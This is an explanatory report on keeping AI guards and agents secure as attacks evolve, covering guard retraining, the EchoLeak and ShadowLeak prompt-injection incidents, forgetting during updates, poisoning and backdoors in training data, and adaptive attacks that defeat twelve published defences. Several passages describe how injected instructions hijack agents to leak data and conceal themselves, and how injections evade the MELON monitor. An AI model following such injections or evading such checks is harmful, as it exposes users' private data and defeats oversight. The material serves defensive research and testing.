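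The system next trains a new version of the guard and scores it from 0 to 100 with a measure called F1, which falls when the guard misses attacks or blocks harmless messages. The system can release the new version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A version that scores below 90 on the new threat goes back for new training data, and anything in between gets an extra round of reinforcement learning. If two attempts fail, people take over.

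A repair took 16 hours, or 24 with the extra round, and people worked for about two of those hours. The company's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. At 50 successful attacks a day, a 90-hour repair would allow about 188 attacks to succeed, and a 16-hour repair about 33. However, the 16 hours don't include the time before anyone spots the threat. The system can search live traffic for unfamiliar subjects, but it reports only groups of at least 30 similar conversations. A new version may also have to wait for a release review.

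From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. One was a jailbreak that rewrote requests in classical Chinese. After the repair, the guard's score against it rose from 72.7 to 96.7, and its score on a published attack of the same kind that wasn't in the training data rose from 74.8 to 94.0. Another repair cut the share of harmless role-play requests that the guard blocked from 67% to less than 2%, while the share of harmful ones it caught rose slightly from 97%.

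The system couldn't handle one threat, which used a language for which little training text exists. The models that wrote the training data were also weak in that language, so the data was poor. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't handle strategies like Crescendo that develop over a conversation. Ming and colleagues kept the human check at the start because an attacker who could add false examples unchecked might poison the guard.

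Finding the threat automatically is still difficult. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guard that flags unusual inputs as possible jailbreaks and trains on them. In its tests, the guard learned to block all the attacks within a median of two updates, while existing guards had blocked as few as 12% of unfamiliar jailbreaks. But when Ming and colleagues tried the guard on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, its detector never triggered, so it never adapted. Sangfor's staff had learned of such gaps mainly from customers.

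### How Google Workspace handles new attacks

Google uses a similar process to protect Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office software from prompt injection. Gavish describes four sources of new attacks: human testers, automated attackers, outside researchers rewarded for reporting weaknesses, and public reports, including social media posts. Google also invites some researchers to attack features before release. Simulated and published attacks enter the same catalogue, so the process combines the anticipatory and reactive cycles.

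Google staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, classify it by technique and harm, and assign a team to fix the flaw it exploits. A program called Simula then generates variants of the attack, which Google splits into one set for training its defences and another for testing them.

Google can change some defences quickly, such as the rules for which tools Gemini may use together, when a user must confirm an action, and which web addresses to remove. It can also block a text pattern. Gavish calls these "point fixes" and says they are faster than retraining a model. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that pattern blocking is best used to contain an attack while slower work continues, such as retraining the classifiers, revising the instructions given to language models that act as guards, and training Gemini on the new attacks.

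Google then simulates attacks on several of its applications with and without the new defence, which shows how much it adds to the other defences. Testing on variants kept out of training is sensible, but if one program wrote both the training and test variants from the same original attack, they may resemble each other more than they resemble an attacker's next attempt. Gavish gives no success rates or repair times, so the public can't tell how well or how quickly the process works.

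### EchoLeak, January to June 2025

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's software would then load the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

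Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, and Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, give the main dates:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Aim built a working attack and reported it to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft tried a first repair |
| May | Microsoft found related problems and released a repair on its own servers |
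| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim published the details |

Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, so it was responding to a private report rather than a known theft. Aim waited for the repair before publishing, which kept the delay from becoming more dangerous. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix this kind of problem. He said this was partly because the weakness was so new that finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining it to them took time. A company can shorten that part of the delay by deciding in advance who will handle such reports.

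Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen other products. Microsoft had prepared for such attacks, but EchoLeak got past its classifier for detecting injections, its filter for removing outside links, and its list of sites from which images could load.

Related weaknesses kept appearing in Copilot after the repair. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes two, Reprompt and SearchLeak, that each required one click. Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and repaired it in January 2026. SearchLeak became public in June 2026. It sent data out through Bing, which, like the Teams service EchoLeak used, was trusted and would fetch an outside address on request. To repair this class of weakness, Microsoft would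 have had to cover every such service or keep Copilot from putting private data in web addresses.

A repair also may not undo what an attacker has already changed. In CoSnitch, a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. Microsoft learned of this in December 2025 and repaired it on 18 August 2026. The United Nations University (UNU) warns that the instructions survived a password change and that the only reliable way to remove them was to review and reset the memory by hand. After an attack, the shop should search its agent's saved notes as well as repair the agent.

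### When a repair comes too late

Responding to an attack depends on somebody noticing it. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise harmful answers after the model had sent them. Data theft is harder to spot. EchoLeak's instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent that worked every time in repeated tests. The agent sent the stolen data from the service's own computers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. At 50 thefts a day, a weakness that went unnoticed for a year would allow more than 18,000 thefts.

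Reacting to attacks is also inadequate when the first successful one is ruinous, as the theory of reactive defence suggested. Peng and colleagues think reaction works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious harm, because the developer may be able to interrupt. It also helps if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before they use it for anything dangerous, because this warns developers who don't ignore harmless-looking jailbreaks.

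If a model's parameters are public, its developer can publish a repaired version but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Someone who wants harmful answers can keep the old version and run it without a guard. A business that runs an open model for its own customers can still repair its copy and control the guard. The repair protects the business but doesn't prevent misuse of other copies.

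Attackers may change methods faster than the defender can release repairs. Suppose they switch to a new method every eight days, succeed 50 times a day with each, and the defender again needs four days to notice and repair it. If each repair stops 93.6% of the remaining attacks, the repairs prevent about 187 of every 400 successes. If the attackers switch every four days, each repair arrives as they move on and prevents only later attempts to reuse the old method. In that case, the shop would gain more from a lower refund limit, which also applies to methods nobody has seen yet.

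## Updating the model repeatedly without losing earlier defences

A model in use for years needs many updates, and training it on the latest attack can undo its defence against an older one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning methods are designed to avoid it while updating one model on a sequence of new tasks or attacks, without retraining from scratch each time.

### Why new training weakens old defences

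Training on new data changes parameters that the model also uses for older inputs. Suppose a spam filter gives "che4p" and "pills" a weight of 3 each. An email with both words scores 6, which is above the threshold of 5, so the filter blocks it. The designer then trains the filter on a new batch that contains a wave of fake invoices and some legitimate emails from a pharmacy. Because of the pharmacy emails, the algorithm lowers the weight of "pills" to 1. The filter now catches the invoices, but "che4p pills" scores only 4 and gets through. The batch contained no old spam, so training never counted this as an error.

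Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that even in a large network, new training tends to disturb what an old task relies on rather than use parameters it hardly needs. Nearly 10% of the change from new training (by squared length) lay along the 0.06% of directions that would raise the old task's error fastest. This made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than random changes of the same size would have, even when the old task was recognising images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. Their explanation is that training on the old task leaves a network that carries signals mainly along a few directions, and new training has to work through the same ones. The experiments used ordinary tasks, not security defences, but a defence that depends on shared parameters is presumably just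 as exposed.

### Measuring what the model has lost

Let A(k, j) be the model's robust accuracy on attack j after update k, meaning the share of inputs it still handles correctly under that attack. After T updates, each for one new attack:

average robustness = (1/T) × Σ A(T, j), summed over attacks 1 to T

forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [ best earlier A(k, j) − A(T, j) ], summed over attacks 1 to T − 1

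If the model has improved on an old attack, that attack counts as zero forgetting. The table gives an example with three updates.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 60% | | |
| After update 2 | 45% | 58% | |
| After update 3 | 35% | 50% | 57% |

The final average is (35 + 50 + 57)/3, or 47.3%. The model has lost 60 − 35 = 25 points on attack 1 and 58 − 50 = 8 points on attack 2, so mean forgetting is 16.5 points. Attack 3 doesn't count yet because the model has had no later update.

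A model that never changes forgets nothing, so a low forgetting score can be misleading. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures intransigence, how far the updated model falls short of one trained on all the data at once. If the model trained on all the data averaged 62% here, intransigence would be 14.7 points. The defender should also look at the lowest figure in the last row, because an attacker who discovers that attack 1 works again has no reason to use the others.

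### Four remedies and their costs

In **replay**, the developer stores some of the attacks and harmless inputs after each update, together with the correct responses, and mixes them with the new data in the next update. The loss then rises if the model stops responding correctly to an old attack. A variant called dark experience replay also stores the earlier model's raw output scores and trains the new model to reproduce them.

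**Penalising changes to important weights.** Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each parameter matters to the old task, then minimises

loss on the new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θᵢ* its value before the update, Fᵢ its importance, and λ (lambda) the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, moving a parameter by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1. Training therefore prefers to change the second parameter.

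In learning without forgetting (LwF), the developer freezes a copy of the model before the update. Training runs the copy and the model being updated on the new examples and penalises differences between their outputs or internal features. This needs no old data, but it preserves the old behaviour only on inputs like the new ones, so the model can lose its defence against an old attack if the new examples include nothing similar.

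To keep earlier defences, a developer can freeze most of the model and train a small new part for each attack. A router selects which parts handle each input. Later training can't overwrite the frozen parts, but they don't help if the router sends the input to other parts.

| Remedy | Storage | Computing | Ability to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples, which may contain private data or working attacks | More examples to train on at each update | Usually good, though replaying refusals can make a model too cautious |
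| Penalising changes | Two extra numbers for each parameter it protects | Estimating importance after each task | Falls as the penalty grows |
| Matching an earlier copy | A second copy of the model | Running that copy on every training example | Suffers when new data contradicts the old copy |
| Specialised parts | A new part or router for each attack | Choosing parts for every input, in use as well as in training | Good for new attacks if the router chooses well |

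### Routing attacks on images

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) combines specialised parts with a light form of replay. Its classifier uses a frozen copy of CLIP, an existing network that matches images with text. Small add-on modules called experts adjust CLIP's internal features. Each attack gets its own router, a single layer that picks a few experts and combines their outputs. Because the attacks share experts, the method averages the old and new parameters of the most active ones to preserve what they learned.

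The type of attack is unknown at deployment, so a separate network, the selector, chooses which router to use. Training the selector requires examples of old attacks. To avoid keeping old images, the method stores only the mean and covariance of each attack's features and generates artificial features from them.

The researchers trained the system on sequences of attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The shortest sequence that used different attack methods began with a one-step gradient attack, followed by four stronger or more elaborate ones. The researchers compared the system with SSEAT, which replays stored examples, and with five kinds of ordinary adversarial training. They extended these five to later attacks by training each model to match the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. The table shows average robust accuracy at the end of each sequence.

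| Attack sequence | Dual-level Defense Routing | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Five different methods | 68.6% | 58.3% |
| Seven different methods | 62.3% | 56.1% |
| One method, with three limits on the change to an image | 46.4% | 45.0% |
| One method, growing weaker | 39.6% | 37.2% |

The gain is about 10 points in the first row but only about 1.5 and 2.5 in the last two, perhaps because the selector does not distinguish well between versions of one method. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was also higher than the baselines' in every sequence.

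Training adjusted 58,000 parameters, compared with at least 82 million for the baselines, and used 19.4 gigabytes of memory instead of 22.5 to 32.5. But the defence depends heavily on the selector. In the five-attack sequence, average robustness was 56.8% with the experts alone, 65.5% with the selector added, and 68.6% with the artificial features as well. Wang and colleagues do not report testing an attack designed to make the selector choose the wrong router, an obvious strategy for an adaptive attacker.

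### Updating a network intrusion detector

Ariffin and colleagues studied a detector that classifies network traffic records as harmless or as one of seven kinds of attack, such as password guessing and floods of requests. The detector learned two kinds of traffic at a time over four rounds of training. In one version of the experiment, harmless traffic appeared only in the first round. In the other, it appeared in every round, as it would on a real network.

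The table gives results after the last round. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all eight kinds of traffic equally, so a rare attack counts as much as harmless traffic. iCaRL stores 2,000 examples and assigns each new record to the class whose stored examples are closest on average.

| Method | Accuracy, harmless traffic in round 1 only | Accuracy, harmless traffic in every round | Macro-F1, harmless traffic in every round |
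|---|---|---|---|
| Training on new data only | 0.5% | 77.1% | 35.4 |
| Penalising changes (EWC) | 3.2% | 77.0% | 34.9 |
| Matching an earlier copy (LwF) | 7.0% | 78.3% | 58.3 |
| iCaRL | 87.7% | 94.7% | 72.4 |
| Replay of 1% of old records | 99.5% | 99.8% | 96.4 |
| Replay of 10% of old records | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6 |

Training only on new data produced a detector that recognised little besides the last kinds of attack it had learned. Adding harmless traffic to every round still left it poor at recognising attacks, with a macro-F1 of 35.4. Its accuracy was about 77%, but a detector that called everything harmless would score about the same, because harmless records make up about 77% of the data. The company would have kept its network running, but most old attacks would have got through.

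Replay worked best by a wide margin, even with only 1% of the old records (about 6,800). But the experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so small differences between the replay versions mean little. The attacks were also fixed recordings, and nobody tried to evade the updated detector.

### Repeated updates to language models

These results are good reason for developers of language models to expect forgetting and to try replay first. The percentages don't carry over to language models, and the ranking of the other remedies might not either. The network detector had to add new output classes in each round, which largely explains why EWC and LwF collapsed. A language model learning to resist a new jailbreak usually has to give a response it already knows, such as a refusal, in a new situation. It also has far more abilities to lose than an image classifier, and attacks on it have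 no clear limit like the maximum change to a pixel.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tried several of the same remedies on language models. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then trained it on mathematics problems. After ordinary training on the mathematics problems, 66.0% of harmful requests succeeded. Dark experience replay reduced this to 0.5% and LwF to under 3%, while EWC left it at 44.8%. LwF was much more useful here than in the intrusion detector. The model solved 24.8% of mathematics problems after ordinary training, but 22.0% with replay and 20.4% with LwF.

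The ranking changed again when the new data contained harmful examples. With 10% harmful data, both methods kept attack success below 3%. With 20%, it rose to 55.6% for LwF but only 3.5% for replay. However, the replay model trained with 10% harmful data refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF. Replay needed few stored safety examples, and cutting them from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

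That experiment had only one update after the safety training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on four harmless tasks in a row, and 16.6% of attacks then succeeded. They reduced this to 6.0% by leaving out the examples that would have changed the parameters most. Many of these examples asked for answers much shorter than the model would normally have written. This method needs no stored attacks. It protects existing safety behaviour from ordinary training but doesn't teach the model to resist new attacks.

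Ming and colleagues ran the most direct test of repeated safety updates, evaluating Sangfor's guard classifier, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, after each of six updates. With F1 scores in place of robust accuracy in the formula above, mean forgetting was only 0.5 points and the final average was 97.9. The largest loss was on requests for help with gambling, where the score fell from 99.0 to 98.2. Scores on five of six general safety benchmarks were higher after the last update than before the first, and the sixth fell by 0.2 points.

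Sangfor preserved its guard's earlier defences by training every version afresh from the same base model, on examples kept from all the updates so far, which is not continual learning in the strict sense. It kept every example that the previous version got wrong or was unsure about, plus some of the easy ones, which came to between 50% and 70% of each new batch. The fifth update also needed a corrective round of reinforcement learning, without which the guard would have lost about 1.5 points on each of several older threats.

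Retraining took about six hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which is cheap for a company with a small guard model. Repeating the whole training of a leading general-purpose model after each new jailbreak would be far too expensive. Its developer could instead repeat only the safety training, starting from a copy saved before that stage. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) used a similar approach in two rounds of training between an attacker and a defender, restarting from the initial models with all the accumulated data. The paper warns that more rounds may still cause forgetting.

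Developers can also put the defence in a component separate from the model. *TRACE* (2026) trains a safety patch for a language model by repeatedly damaging the model's safety with further training and then adjusting the patch to restore it, which is meant to keep the patch working as the model changes. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores the defence in an external memory and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Each entry describes when to block a type of attack and when to allow a similar harmless request, which should reduce the over-refusal seen in earlier guards of this kind. However, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging several add-on modules can undo the safety assumptions under which developers tested each one, so developers need to test the combination as well.

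None of these experiments tests a large general-purpose model over many updates against people who keep inventing attacks. Sangfor's result is good evidence that a small guard can keep its defences for six updates if the developer retrains it on everything, but much weaker evidence about a model that has to learn each new defence on top of the last.

### When attackers supply the training data

A system that learns from live attacks is open to poisoning, as the face-recognition login was. If the shop automatically trained its guard on every suspicious email, an attacker could send ordinary refund requests made to look suspicious until the guard learned to block honest customers.

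Earlier research on poisoning continual learning mostly looked at attacks that make a model forget. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) studied attacks that stop a model from learning something new, either in the poisoned update or in the next one. They call a combination of blocked learning and forgetting "catastrophic learning". A defender's repair could therefore fail because of data collected before anyone knew the repair would be needed.

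Researchers ran 4,480 simulations of attacks on three continual learning methods, using small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Giving an entire update the wrong labels reduced accuracy on the targeted class by up to 62 percentage points for digits and 40 for objects. Subtler attacks changed fewer than half of an update's images, too slightly for a person to notice easily. These usually left the model almost unable to recognise the class it was supposed to learn in that update. The same subtle attacks had mixed results when aimed at the next update, and sometimes the model learned the new class better than it would have without the attack.

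The simulated attackers controlled much or all of the data in an update, and the subtle attacks also required access to the model or a good imitation of it. An outsider who can only send emails to the shop would have a much harder job, though an employee with access to the training data might not. The experiments tested no defences or language models, so they show that the danger exists but provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice.

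The stored examples used for replay are another target, because one successful change to them can affect every later update. Ariffin and colleagues gave all the stored records the wrong labels, and their detector's accuracy fell from 99.95% to about 0.5%, even when the store held only 1% of old records. Any operator would notice that. They also planted a hidden pattern that taught the detector to treat certain attacks as harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but at least 95% of attacks with the pattern got through in the six cases where the measurement was valid. (In three others, their method of estimating success gave impossible values above 100%.)

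### Checks on each update

The shop can reduce these risks with four checks:

1. **Provenance.** Record where each training example came from, who labelled it and which version of the model received it. Limit how much any one source can contribute. A limit of five emails per account would still let someone with 50 accounts supply 250 examples, so the shop should also group accounts that share a payment card or address.
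2. **Quarantine.** Keep new examples out of training until someone has reproduced the attack and checked the label. Restrict who can change the stored examples, and recheck a sample of them regularly.
3. **Regression tests.** Rerun the saved attacks and honest requests, using test cases that never enter the training data. Also check that the model has learned the new defence, since poisoned data may have blocked it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends including the system's memory and tools in the evaluation.
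4. **Rollback.** Save each version of the model with its training data, instructions and settings. Release a new version to a small share of users first, and decide beforehand what result would make the shop withdraw it.

The third check should compare each attack's score with the best earlier score on that attack. Sangfor's 5-point limit applies only to the loss since the previous version, so a guard could lose 4 points in each of five updates, 20 in all, and pass every time. Regression tests may also miss hidden patterns, because the defender doesn't know what to test for. Provenance and quarantine protect better against these.

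The shop has to remove the poisoned examples from the data store, or the next update will train on them again even if the shop has rolled back the model. It then has to retrain from a version that never learned from them. This is easier if every version starts from the same clean base, as Sangfor's does, than if each one builds on the last.

All these checks delay repairs, which gives attackers more time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests stricter release checks for tools that can do serious harm and looser ones for assistants that can only read. The shop could test a change to its refund agent for several days while a person approves refunds, but release an update to its opening-hours assistant the same afternoon.

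## Testing the defence against attackers who adapt to it

Rerunning saved attacks after each update shows whether a model has kept its old defences. It shows much less about how the model would handle a real attacker, who chooses an attack after the defence is in place and can study the new version to find a way past it. The saved attacks were usually written for other systems, and the developer may have trained on them.

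A static test can make a useless defence look perfect. The AgentDojo benchmark's standard injection never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so a filter that did nothing would have shown an attack success rate of 0%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for injections aimed at that model, and it found a working one in 75% of the test cases. Google DeepMind saw a similar gap between the success rates of old and revised attacks on Gemini.

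A defence that lets published attacks through is certainly weak, so static tests are useful for ruling out weak defences. Passing one shows only that the defence is worth testing against attackers who adapt to it.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The defences were of four types. Prompting defences add text to the model's input, and training defences train the model on known attacks. Filtering defences use a guard classifier to screen the model's inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

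| Family | Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell the user's request from outside data | 95% or more |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside data | 95% or more |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
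| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 90% or more for each |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Tests whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% |
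| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for repeated actions | 95% |

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign only 2% of the time, so the adaptive attacker succeeded almost 50 times as often. The Data Sentinel figure measures something slightly different, because the attacker had to pass the check and switch the model to another task, such as from judging sentiment to spotting spam. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

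All the attacks follow the same loop:

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes one or more candidate attacks.
2. **Score.** The attacker runs them on the defended system and grades the results.
3. **Select.** The attacker keeps the most promising ones.
4. **Update.** The attacker uses what worked to write the next batch.

In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight injections at a time, and another language model graded each from 1 to 10. The grades gave the search direction before any injection worked, which a record of success or failure alone could not have done. Before each new batch, the program showed Gemini some injections from a varied set of strong candidates, along with the defended system's responses. The program could query the system up to 800 times per case.

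In the reinforcement learning version, the attacking model first read the developers' paper on how the defence worked. It then made five successive attempts in each of 32 sessions per case, and training reinforced the attempts that scored best. The researchers used a gradient method only against RPO, and it succeeded 96% of the time. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked agents for $20,000 in prizes.

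A search program and human contestants attacked the same 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one contestant succeeded in each. This comparison favours people, since hundreds of them could try a scenario while the program ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. A typical contestant therefore wasn't necessarily better than the program.

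One limitation of the study is that Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. They wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much computing an attack would need. In practice, the searches were fairly short. The median successful search on AgentDojo took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and most searches gained little after 200.

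The success rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because they measure different things. RPO's 98% counts harmful answers to jailbreaks, while the figures for Spotlighting count hijacked agents. The rates also vary by model. Search beat Spotlighting in 99% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 47% with GPT-5 Mini. The researchers left out CaMeL and similar designs, which settle the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore no reason to abandon those designs.

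### How to run a sound test

Suppose the shop has trained its customer-service agent, added a guard classifier, and wants to know whether the combination would stop a determined thief. The failures of the 12 defences suggest this procedure:

1. **Disclose the defence.** The shop should give testers the design of the guard and a copy of the system to practise on. MELON shows how much this matters. It runs the agent a second time with a request merely to summarise the data, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. A search that knew nothing about this succeeded in 76% of cases. One that knew the design reached 95%, after it learned to write injections that switched themselves off during a summary.
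2. **Attack the whole system.** The testers should optimise each attack against the agent, the guard and the refund software together, and see the guard's score as well as the agent's reply. Nasr and colleagues did this with the filters. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notices, which a filter can't block without also blocking real ones.
3. **Vary the method.** If one search program fails, the defence may have stopped only that program. The shop should try at least one method that works differently.
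4. **State the budget.** The report should give the number of queries, the cost and the hours of human work, and plot successes against attempts. If the curve is still rising at the end, the test stopped too early.
5. **Include people.** The shop should count the scenarios in which anyone succeeds, because success rates per attempt depend heavily on who takes part. In one scenario, people succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text can hardly make an agent easier to hijack, so the contestants or their methods probably differed.
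6. **Check the scorer by hand.** Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This earned high scores but revealed little about the defence.
7. **Measure harmless use.** PIGuard let through the fewest attacks of the four filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished from 74% to 39%. An agent that does half as much work gives attackers fewer openings too.

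An academic group may not be able to afford a competition. Nasr and colleagues suggest that its members at least spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, and make it easy for others to try.

### Whether self-play answers the criticism

Nasr and colleagues think the training defences failed for the same reason as early adversarial training on images. Developers trained the models on attacks prepared beforehand, so the models learned to resist those attacks and little else. In their view, only training that optimises new attacks against the model as it learns has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

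Self-play partly meets this demand, because the attacks keep adapting to the defender. But the released GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red after GPT-Red had stopped learning. The search program TAP often succeeded against MAGIC's defender, even though that defender had trained against an attacker that kept learning.

It is better to test with attacks from outside the company. Gray Swan, a security company, built a benchmark with Anthropic and the British and American government institutes for AI security. According to TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor,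 GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, although OpenAI's own tests showed steady progress from one model to the next. This suggests that GPT-5.6's extra resistance to GPT-Red carried over poorly to these attacks. The comparison doesn't show what self-play adds to a model that never had it, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.5 with attacks from an early version of GPT-Red.

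Results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 show the same pattern. The table compares their results on the Gray Swan benchmark with those on OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injections, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Version | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's tests, average success rate |
|---|---|---|
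| Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The two tests rank the versions in opposite orders, so a customer who chose Luna because of OpenAI's figures would have chosen the version that was most vulnerable in Gray Swan's test.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in a comparison that its own model wins. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks that nobody revised for each model. If fixed attacks succeed 20% of the time, that is good evidence that a model is vulnerable, but Opus 5's 2.0% rate is much weaker evidence that it would withstand an attacker who adapts.

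### A swarm of attackers

Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test on its own Gemini 4 Argon and six other models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) divided 16 agents into eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 injections, for a total of 320 per scenario. The agents could see the best attempts so far, leave notes for their teammates and read summaries of the other teams' notes.

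The injected instructions in the 100 scenarios have deliberately harmless goals. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and an injection in the booking confirmation is meant to make the agent record blood pressure readings in a health app. A model might refuse to steal a password only because theft is a crime. If it also ignores the blood pressure request, it has probably learned not to take instructions from outsiders.

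The table shows the share of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded, first with the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacking model and then with Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
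| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to attack than the others, but a perfect result can mean that the attacker was too weak. A tester whose only attacking model was Gemini 3.8 Flash would have reported perfect resistance, and two older attacking models also scored zero. Attacks that people wrote for the public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

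Even 34% may be too low, because the swarm used a fixed list of strategies in these tests. When Kurakin and colleagues let it add new strategies as it found them, its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries rose from 66% to 95%. A real attacker would also use what it learned from one victim against the next.

On the other hand, the researchers had turned off the protections that Google runs outside the model, and a harmless goal is probably easier to achieve than theft. In a separate test on AgentDojo, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections on. A swarm built on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 cases within 25 queries, compared with 2 of 80 for an existing open-source attack. This test used a different attacker and benchmark and a much smaller budget, so it doesn't show how much the outside protections helped.

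### What a rate per attempt means

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of about 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct injections sounds negligible, but an attacker can usually try again. If each of n independent attempts has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the 0.05% figure and to Sol's 3.77% for indirect injections.

| Attempts | At 0.05% per attempt | At 3.77% per attempt |
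|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 32% |
| 100 | 5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. In an earlier Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some cases were probably much harder than others, as in NIST's tests of repeated attacks.

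The formula can therefore overestimate the danger to one well-protected target. But an attacker with many possible targets can look for the easy ones. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised, only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes were spread across 13 of the 37 scenarios.

The formula can also understate the danger, because an adaptive attacker's later attempts may be better than the earlier ones. When the swarm's budget against Gemini 4 Argon increased from 150 queries to 320, its success rate rose from 13% to 34%, with no sign of levelling off by the end of the test.

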